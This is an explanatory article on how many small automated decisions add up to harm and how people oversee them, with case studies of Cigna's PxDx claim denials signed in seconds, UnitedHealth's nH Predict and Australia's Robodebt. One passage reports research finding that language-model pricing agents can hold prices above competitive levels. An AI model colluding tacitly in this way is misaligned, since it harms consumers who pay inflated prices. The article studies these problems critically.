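# Human oversight of the cumulative effects of many automated decisions

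## How small automated decisions add up and how people oversee them

An automated decision is a choice that software makes, or proposes so strongly that people usually accept it. Software now makes such choices about when a heating system starts, what an online seller charges and which message appears first on a screen. Human oversight is the supervision of this software by people with the authority to influence what it does. Much of the law on this subject deals with single decisions and requires that somebody can check and reverse them. The cumulative, or aggregate, effect of automated decisions is the combined result of many of them, and it can be harmful even when hardly any of the decisions is wrong.

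A smart thermostat, for example, saves energy by letting a house cool at night, and starts the heating again before the household gets up. According to the energy trade publication Utility Dive, Cornell University researchers analysed data volunteered by owners of one brand and found an average morning peak in heating demand 40% higher than in earlier estimates, which had left out the reheating after the automatic night-time setting. Max Zhang, one of the researchers, did not call this a problem yet because few homes in the region heat with electric heat pumps, but it becomes one as more homes do.

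Nobody chose the peak in electricity demand that these thermostats produce together. Each household wanted a warm kitchen and a smaller bill, and the manufacturer designed a schedule that suits one house. The electricity company has to supply the peak but set none of the thermostats. An inspector who examined any one thermostat would find it working properly. In 1966, long before software was involved, the economist Alfred Kahn named this pattern the "tyranny of small decisions".

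Small decisions reach a large total by addition, by correlation and by interaction, and often by more than one of these at once.

### Addition

Automated decisions can add up even when nothing connects them, because each does a little harm or uses a little of something scarce. The total can still be small, as it is in this example of electricity use by AI services. Google Cloud estimates that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, less than nine seconds of television. A billion such prompts a day would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a year. That would be roughly 0.02% of the 485 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, says all data centres consumed in 2025.

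Making each AI task more efficient does not cap total energy use, because the number and mix of tasks can change. Video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks (in which an AI system carries out a chain of actions) can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text tasks, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports the agency's newest projection of about 1,000 terawatt-hours for all data centres by 2030, double the present figure.

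### Correlation

For over a century, power grids have relied on customers not acting together. A single refrigerator or motor draws power in unpredictable spikes, but across millions of users the spikes come at different moments and average out. Engineers measure this effect with the diversity factor, which is the sum of all customers' individual peaks divided by the peak the grid actually has to meet. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood, et al., 2026) gives a typical range of 1.4 to 3.0 for residential lines. Utilities therefore build for a peak 30 to 70% lower than it would be if every customer peaked at once.

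Automated decisions that share a cause tend to go the same way at once, so their effects cancel out less. The cause may be a price signal, a clock, or one model inside the hiring software of many employers (an instance of algorithmic monoculture). *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale* (2025) describes a smart oven that sets its clock over the internet. When a cook used the timer, the heating switched on at the start of each minute, and without the timer the pattern vanished. The effect of thousands of such ovens remains a projection, but in July 2024 a single transmission fault in Northern Virginia led data centres drawing about 1.5 gigawatts to drop off the grid within seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, compared the event to the abrupt loss of a large nuclear plant. Dropping off may well be the right response for one facility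 when the voltage dips, but all of these facilities responded to the same dip.

Some of this is easy to fix. Cornell programmed the heat pumps in its graduate housing to start after a random delay, which guards against a surge. The delay doesn't reduce the broader morning peak, because residents still get up at about the same time.

Even a slight correlation between errors can make their total much less predictable. If software makes a million decisions and gets 1% of them wrong, the expected number of errors is 10,000. If the errors are independent, chance typically moves that number by about 100 either way. If the errors of any two decisions instead have a correlation of 0.01, the expected number is still 10,000, but the typical deviation grows to almost 10,000. One batch may contain hardly any errors and the next 30,000. This correlation would be hard to notice by comparing two files,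 because it raises the probability that both are wrong only from one in 10,000 to about two in 10,000. A shared cause can also make all the decisions right together, if that cause happens to be sound.

The general formula follows in a few steps. Take N decisions, each with variance σ², and let r be the average correlation between pairs. The variance of their sum has N terms for the decisions themselves and N(N − 1) terms for the pairs, which gives Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average, (σ²/N)(1 + (N − 1)r). Independent decisions would have σ²/N. The effective number of independent decisions is the number that would produce the same variance:

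N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Survey statisticians call the same denominator the "design effect" and use it to correct for samples whose members resemble one another. The table gives the effective number for three strengths of correlation.

| Decisions (N) | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

If the outcomes of any two decisions have a correlation of r = 0.01, a million decisions behave like about 100 independent ones, and the first 10,000 already behave like about 99. The ceiling is 1/r, however many decisions follow. Each outcome depends partly on chance specific to that decision and partly on factors it shares with the others. The chance part averages out as the number of decisions grows, but the shared part doesn't, because every new decision repeats it. For AI agents that all read the same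 evidence, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) separates two such shared parts, the noise in the evidence and the errors of the agents' common base model, and adding agents removes neither.

Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.01. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the errors of 15 models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates. The errors of different models correlated at 0.591, which made 30 answers equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than between families. On this kind of task, switching suppliers would therefore have added little independence.

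Correlation can increase the rate of rare disasters much more than it increases the ordinary scatter that the formula describes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. When the variables that drove their answers had a correlation of 0.2, this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 it happened about once in 67. Disagreement that might have warned a reviewer also became less common. At least two advisers took each side on 95% of questions when the advisers were independent, but on only 63% when the correlation was 0.5. The data are synthetic, and a different model of the dependence between advisers would give different increases.

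### Interaction

Automated decisions can interact even when only two programs are involved and they share no common cause, because each decision changes the conditions for the next. The biologist Michael Eisen recorded a simple case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post that the AI Incident Database has archived. Two sellers offered new copies of an out-of-print textbook. Once a day, one set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other then set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, probably because it did not have the book and would have to buy a copy to resell. Each rule is defensible for one shop, but the product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so every round raised both prices by 27%. The higher price rose from about $2.2 million to $23.7 million in ten rounds before somebody noticed. Had the product been below 1,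 the same loop would have pushed the prices down.

Interactions between automated decisions are usually hard to see. Stephanie Assad and co-authors studied the margins of petrol stations after pricing software spread. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. This fits well with an interaction between the two stations' software. The researchers had to infer adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, and they used decisions taken at the brands' headquarters to separate the software's effect from the reasons for buying it. Language models have since begun to set prices too. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that they can hold prices above the competitive level, though whether they do depends on their set-up and their rivals.

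Interaction also explains why a decision can be helpful when few people make it and harmful when many do. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (2017) shows that if 1% of appliances avoid the expensive evening hour, the evening peak falls and the grid needs its reserve power plants less, but that this benefit holds only up to a certain number of appliances. Simulations of a rural power line in *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (2026) went past that number. When each household's devices minimised their own costs, the line's peak was higher than under random or fixed charging times in every winter, spring and autumn week tested, although a trial in a few homes would have looked successful.

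### Where a person can stand

People can supervise automated decisions from several positions, and their position determines what they can see. In its 2019 guidelines, summarised in ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, the EU's expert group on AI named three: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the software takes it. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), approval suits separate actions with long intervals between them, such as planning a trajectory, and watching suits situations in which people cannot decide fast enough. A human in command has final authority over the system, including whether to use it, and can set goals and limits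 in advance and judge the results as a whole.

Two broader terms describe what people oversee in any of these positions. Per-decision review means that a person checks single decisions, before they take effect or on appeal. Oversight of the total means that people measure the combined result, set limits on it and can change or stop the system that produces it. A person on the loop may be doing either, depending on whether the screen shows individual cases or their combined result.

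*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on Baum and Laux's distinction between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. A person in the loop, such as an approver, is constitutive, because the process yields no output without their contribution. A person on the loop is corrective, because they stand outside the process but can change or override its results. On this account, only the corrective role is oversight in the full sense. An approver is part of the process, so somebody else has to check how the process performs with the approver in it.

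European law leans towards the corrective role. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), overseers under the EU AI Act should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene, and reverse, override or disregard outputs. They should also be alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Most of these powers apply to individual outputs, so an overseer could use all of them on one thermostat without learning that many thermostats together contribute to the morning peak.

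High volume further weakens the review of individual decisions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the effects on reviewers when AI agents act faster than people can review. Reviewers stop forming their own view, repeated requests for approval wear them down, and in time they may lose the skill to judge the work. This can happen unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review exists in name only once volume persistently exceeds capacity, and looks at limiting the volume instead. One of its examples is the preprint server arXiv, which in 2026 began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. The total number of papers can still grow, because anyone may become a submitter.

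Reviewing individual decisions remains useful even when totals are measured, because a system with an excellent average may still wrong a particular person, and only someone who looks at that person's case will find out. Reviewing individual cases, in turn, can miss a harmful total. Overseeing totals also raises the question of whose goals the overseer should apply, since a peak on the grid or a rise in fuel prices affects people who never dealt with the system's operator. Iyad Rahwan, in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), objected to the idea that putting an expert in the loop solves the problem of regulation, because it leaves out the role of society as a whole.

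### Four questions for each case

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four things a reviewer needs for real control: relevant information, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene and a way to change the result. Without these, approval is largely a formality. Someone responsible for the total effect of many decisions needs the same four things.

Bashir and colleagues explain that electricity meters on the grid record only cumulative use, so the utility knows the total but not which devices produced it. Customers know their devices but not the total, so often no one has both pieces of information.

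A body that can measure the cumulative effect of automated decisions may have no power to act on it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that most jurisdictions allow tacitly collusive pricing, in which sellers keep prices high without explicit communication. A competition authority could therefore confirm a 28% rise in petrol margins and still find no offence.

Electricity use by data centres grows over years, which leaves time for public debate. But the demand of a single cluster of computers that trains AI models can swing by tens to hundreds of megawatts in a second, while the automatic controls that balance the grid work over minutes. A person could not approve each swing in time, so people have to set limits in advance.

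How much it helps to find a problem afterwards depends on whether its effects can be undone. The first seller cut its price for the fly book to $106.23 the day after the peak, the second followed, and nothing was left to repair. But a motorist who has paid an inflated margin does not get the money back when prices fall, so finding the problem afterwards helps only later customers.

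## Health insurance denials signed off by doctors in seconds

Many US states require a health insurer to have one of its doctors review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. The doctor is a human in the loop, who must sign each denial before it goes out. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, an insurer that covered or administered health plans for 18 million people, were signing denials without opening the patients' files. The report drew on internal documents and on former Cigna doctors and executives, several of whom spoke anonymously.

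### How the software and the doctors divided the work

A doctor who bills an insurer sends one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the pair with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure necessary. If the pair is on the list, the software pays the claim. Otherwise it marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. One said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

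Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims by this method in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. That is about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per file, the same denials would have taken 50,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 145 doctors. Three medical directors accounted for more than 260,000 PxDx denials over two months in early 2022, according to Cigna's monthly scorecards.

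The speed also helps explain why there were so many denials. According to former executives, an ordinary denial passes through a nurse and a medical director and can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying for a cheap test cost less than denying it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the PxDx list a test of the autonomic nervous system for which it had until then paid every claim. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. The change would have lost money at a few hundred dollars per review but was profitable without review, and Cigna added the test.

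If doctors had really been required to open each file, Cigna would have gone back to paying many small claims, so there would have been fewer denials as well as fewer errors among them. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the system, told ProPublica that manual review would be inefficient and would mean hiring many more medical directors. In his view, everyone gains when health costs fall and insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care.

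Per-decision review eventually worked for one patient, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which only a test could have documented. Seven months after the blood was drawn, an outside reviewer found the test justified, and Cigna paid. *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, a commentary in the trade publication RACmonitor, calls this case a poor example, though its writer has little doubt that Cigna and every other insurer deny claims they should pay.

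Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand without anybody opening the patient's file.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna (2023) responded in July to what it called media misrepresentations. In a longer statement, it said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. According to the company, nobody goes without care because the check comes after treatment, and providers in its network should not bill patients for refused claims. It also said that doctors can resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code, and that the savings go to the employers and other clients that pay for the plans.

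These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, the software checked about five million in two months and paid 4.7 million of them without delay. But neither the approval rate nor the 1.2 seconds shows how many of the denials were wrong. Some claims with a mismatched code should be denied, even after a ten-minute review by a doctor.

Cigna says that PxDx largely follows the practice of the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. But ProPublica found that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims and does not reject payment on medical grounds.

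Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). Taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as a judge must at that stage, he wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot provide oversight for the algorithm. Cigna had argued that its medical directors made the decisions, as the health plans promised. Hilton (2025) reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that Drozd rejected a reading of the plans that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

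The order also distinguishes a remedy for one patient from a remedy for everyone affected. It draws on an earlier appeals ruling, which reasoned that paying one person's benefits leaves the insurer's method in place for everyone else. Only an injunction could change the method. But a patient seeking one must first show that the software handled their own claim. Three plaintiffs could not show this, because a Cigna medical officer declared that the company had sent them no PxDx denial letters and they had no evidence to the contrary.

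By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and a parallel class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the California plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent three million Cigna members. Under the timetable both sides proposed, Cigna has until January 2027 to oppose the request, so a judgment on whether the denials were lawful is still some way off.

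### The UnitedHealth case and the 90% figure

The law firm behind the California suit also sued UnitedHealth, another large insurer, in November 2023 over different software, nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within Medicare. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, the suit cites a Stat News investigation that found that UnitedHealth pressed employees to stop paying for rehabilitation that ran past the predicted date. Such a decision can come during a patient's stay, whereas PxDx checks bills for treatment already given.

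The *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew the model had a 90% error rate. BenefitsPRO (2023) explains that this figure comes from patients' appeals to federal administrative law judges, who reverse about 90% of the denials. The Hospitalist adds that, according to the suit, only 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

These two percentages cannot establish an error rate for all denials. Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims, 200 patients appeal, and judges reverse 180 of the denials. Nobody has examined the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, and a case reaches a judge only after earlier levels of appeal have failed.

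UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations and points out that the court has not certified a class. The company also says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage determinations. The remaining part of the case is a contract dispute about whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide on claims.

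The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites better evidence of the overall effect, a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth, the subsidiary that supplies nH Predict, in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but other changes that came with naviHealth may have contributed to it, and some of the additional denials may have been correct. The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and how the company's internal AI Review Board supervised it. It did not order the company to hand over the model's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs will be able to study the supervision but not rerun the model.

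### What a random sample can measure

A random-sample audit could supply the number missing from both cases. An auditor draws denials at random, opens each file and decides afresh whether the insurer should have paid. If a share p of all denials is wrong, the share found in a sample of n files has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and 95% of such samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Setting that margin equal to e and solving for n gives

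n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this is 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 files. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 304 hours, less than 1% of the time for a full review. The sample size hardly depends on the number of denials, so about 1,825 files would also be enough for three million. For an auditor with no prior estimate of the error rate, the safe choice would be 9,604 files, the number needed when half of all denials are wrong.

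The table applies this to 300,000 denials. It assumes, for illustration, that 5% of them are wrong and that anyone who opens a file judges it correctly. It also assumes that people are no more likely to appeal a wrongful denial than a correct one.

| Method | Files opened | Doctors' time (hours) | Wrong denials found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in batches | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Random-sample audit | 1,825 | 304 | about 91 |
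| Appeals by 5% of patients | 15,000 | 2,500 | 750 |
| Ten minutes for every file | 300,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |

The audit would show that between 12,000 and 18,000 people had received wrongful denials, but it would identify only about 91 of them. The rest would still have their bills, and only a review of their own files or a correction of the method would help them.

The auditor can go further with software like PxDx, because the software's errors have shared causes. If the list omits a diagnosis that justifies a certain test, the software denies every claim with that pair of codes. Once the same pair appears several times among the 91 errors, the insurer can correct the list and reprocess all the affected claims without opening their files. The sample will usually miss rare mistakes. A faulty pair that accounts for 30 of the 300,000 denials has only about a 17% chance of appearing in it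 at all.

The auditor should draw single claims at random from the whole pile, because the shared causes may also make errors within a batch resemble one another. Pulling whole batches of 50 that one doctor signed together would be more convenient, but with a correlation of 0.1 between errors in a batch, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the audit would need about 10,800 files for the same precision.

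### Laws that rely on per-decision review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

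Under this wording the signature matters, since a decision to which a person contributed may no longer be "solely" automated. European data protection authorities have therefore advised that token review is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A European insurer probably could not avoid Article 22 by having doctors sign denials in batches.

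Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives overseers of high-risk AI systems powers such as overriding an output. Its rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system like PxDx might fall outside the Act altogether, even though PxDx produced 300,000 denials in two months. The Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, and Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes.

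California's law avoids that gap. The state already had the rule the Cigna plaintiffs invoke, that only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional may deny a request for reasons of medical necessity. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, extends it to artificial intelligence, algorithms and other software tools. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances, which a doctor who never opens the file cannot do. SB 1120 also provides some oversight of the cumulative effect, because insurers must periodically review a tool's performance and outcomes and let the regulator inspect it, but it sets no maximum error rate. The law's reach is also uncertain, because ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides many state rules that affect employers' health plans, with an exception for laws that regulate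 insurance.

### How well reviewers catch errors

Requiring a person to look at each case helps only if that person notices when the software is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested this with students on a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the instruments contradicted, students followed the recommendation in about 65% of cases.

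Professional experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% and 46% correctly. All of them could see the image and knew that their own judgement counted.

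Other experiments found no special deference to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert, though people may still follow bad advice from either. In the second study, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person it concerned. A 2026 field experiment in admissions found that reviewers were not swayed by which score they saw.

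The information and time available to reviewers probably explain part of this variation. Habit can also contribute, as it does among users of AI agents. If the former employees are right, bias was hardly an issue at Cigna, because the medical directors had the formal power to reject the software's result but did not open the file, so they had nothing to compare it with.

The experiments are also relevant to audits, because an auditor who sees the original denial may be inclined to agree with it. A safer audit would give the auditor the patient's file without the software's result and include some claims that the software approved.

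### Overseeing the institution

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also found that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because having a human reviewer offers reassurance and shifts responsibility away from agencies and vendors.

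Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human review works. The public or its representatives would then examine this justification and decide whether the agency may go ahead. In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, took a broadly similar view in a paper on human oversight of automated decision-making. It concluded that many common assumptions about how people supervise such systems are too optimistic.

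Green's test would require Cigna to find out how often doctors who read the file overturn a PxDx denial. Cigna could have measured this in a trial on 1,825 files before the first batch went out, and repeated the trial whenever the list changed. Patients like van Terheyden would still need appeals, but when appeals are the only check, a faulty method can run for years, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

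The proposal is harder to apply to a private insurer, which doesn't need public approval for its internal software. State insurance regulators come closest to filling the approver's role, but they need to know how a system works before they can judge it. The Maryland Insurance Administration was responding to a reporter's description of PxDx when it warned that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law.

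## Australia's Robodebt scheme and its one-by-one appeals

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used software to demand repayment of welfare benefits from more than 400,000 people. The scheme became known as Robodebt because in most cases no official looked at the file before the demand went out. People could appeal against a debt, and hundreds of them won, but each win corrected only one debt, and the government kept using the faulty calculation until a court case in 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

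### How averaging created debts

Australia pays a benefit to people who are studying or looking for work. The amount depends on what they earn each fortnight, which they report themselves. The tax office has records only of what each employer paid the person over a longer period, often the whole tax year. Robodebt compared the two records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the software spread the annual income from the tax data evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, a method known as income averaging. If the result for a fortnight was higher than the person had reported, the Department of Human Services asked them for evidence. Those who could not provide any, or did not reply, received a demand to repay the supposed overpayment.

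A person might earn $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, at $2,000 a fortnight, then lose the job and live on benefits for the second half. They correctly report no income while on benefits.

| Per fortnight | First half (working) | Second half (on benefits) |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Error | $1,000 too low | $1,000 too high |

The average is wrong in all 26 fortnights. It is too low in 13 of them, but the person received no benefits in those fortnights, so the errors don't cancel out. In the other 13, averaging adds $13,000 of income that the person never earned. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. An income of $1,000 would reduce it by $450, so over 13 fortnights the software would find an overpayment of $5,850. The 10% penalty that the department added brings the demand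 to $6,435, although the person owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. Exact employment dates would have prevented the error in the example, because the software often spread income only over the period the employer stated. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

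The law bases each benefit payment on a person's income in that fortnight, so that help arrives when they have little or no money. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging income might therefore be inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

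### What the staff checks had done

Centrelink, the government's welfare payment service, had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer checked the file and contacted the person. If the discrepancy remained, the officer required the employer to supply more specific payment information. From September 2016, when the online system was fully running, the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

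The government had a reason to automate, since pursuing the 866,857 possible overpayments it had identified from three financial years would have taken 43 years at the old pace. Carney (2018) notes in *Robo-Debt Illegality* that only 7% of discrepancies had previously led to debts. But staff had time to review only about 7% of discrepancies (20,000 out of about 290,000 a year), so the figure does not show that the other 93% were false alarms. The Royal Commission thought the reviewed files had probably already yielded most of the money, since staff had started with the most promising ones.

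The old reviews had both checked debts and limited their number, much as the cost of a doctor's time had once made small denials unprofitable for Cigna. Robodebt removed both the check and the limit. Recipients had to do the work instead, documenting earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Anyone who had moved and never saw the letter could receive a debt by default.

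According to the department's own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The department had launched that system without properly evaluating the pilots. Even a random-sample audit, which would also have suited Cigna, could have revealed the problem.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, or about $4,100 each on average. The government collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 of them, an average of about $2,000 each. These sums do not measure how much people owed. The debts were unlawful because averaging could not prove them, and recalculation showed that some people owed at least as much as they had paid.

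### Why successful appeals did not stop the scheme

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered government decisions. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, by the tribunal's president (Kyrou, 2024), describes its two levels. At the first, hearings were private, only the person appealing took part, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Either that person or the government could then go to the second level, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published the outcome.

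Between 2016 and 2022, first-level members made 431 decisions in which they were not satisfied that averaging gave an accurate debt, and about 114 in which they accepted it in the circumstances of the case. They rejected averaging almost four times as often as they accepted it, but there was only one such decision for every 800 people with a debt. Many of the remaining people would have struggled to appeal, because the department did not explain in its notices how it had calculated the debt.

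Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, heard one of these appeals in early 2017. He asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department sent written submissions that left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful, and nobody from the department attended. In March, Carney ruled that averaging could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, corrected the individual case and continued averaging.

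A single ruling like Carney's could have been enough to stop the scheme if it had reached somebody with the duty and the power to change the method. Its reasoning, that averaging alone cannot prove a debt, applied to every debt based only on averaging. Overturning one of Cigna's denials, by contrast, shows little about the others, because each depends on a different patient's condition.

The head of the Department of Social Services had a legal duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, but officials did not pass on the adverse ones. They also did not mention those decisions to tribunal members in later cases, so each new appellant had to win the same argument again. Yet someone was counting the adverse decisions, because the exhibits of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) include an email with the subject line "A third 'Set Aside' OCI case at AAT1 Level (now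 there's a fourth!)". OCI was the online system's official name, and AAT1 was the first level of the tribunal.

The department did not appeal against any of these rulings. InDaily (2023) reported that Carney told the Royal Commission the department had normally "rapidly appealed" decisions that touched a major policy. A second-level decision would have been public, and the losing side could have taken the legal question to the Federal Court, though the decision would not have bound later tribunal members as a court judgment does. In May 2018 department staff recommended against one challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". According to Austaxpolicy, the one case that had reached the second level by then or soon after came from a recipient who had already won the point about fortnightly income but still thought the debt was too high.

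The department justified carrying on by pointing out that tribunal members disagreed about averaging, as they did in the 114 cases. But its own litigation principles listed the need to clarify a significant point of law as a reason to consider an appeal, so the disagreement was an argument for seeking a public ruling. In a 2023 University of Sydney commentary, Carney accused the government of having "gamed" the tribunal.

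The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could examine the scheme as a whole and did so in early 2017. Officials first supplied new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 warning but falsely said the scheme had changed since then. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information, and ministers cited it against critics for the next two years. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution because key admissions they had made during the investigation could not be used in criminal court.

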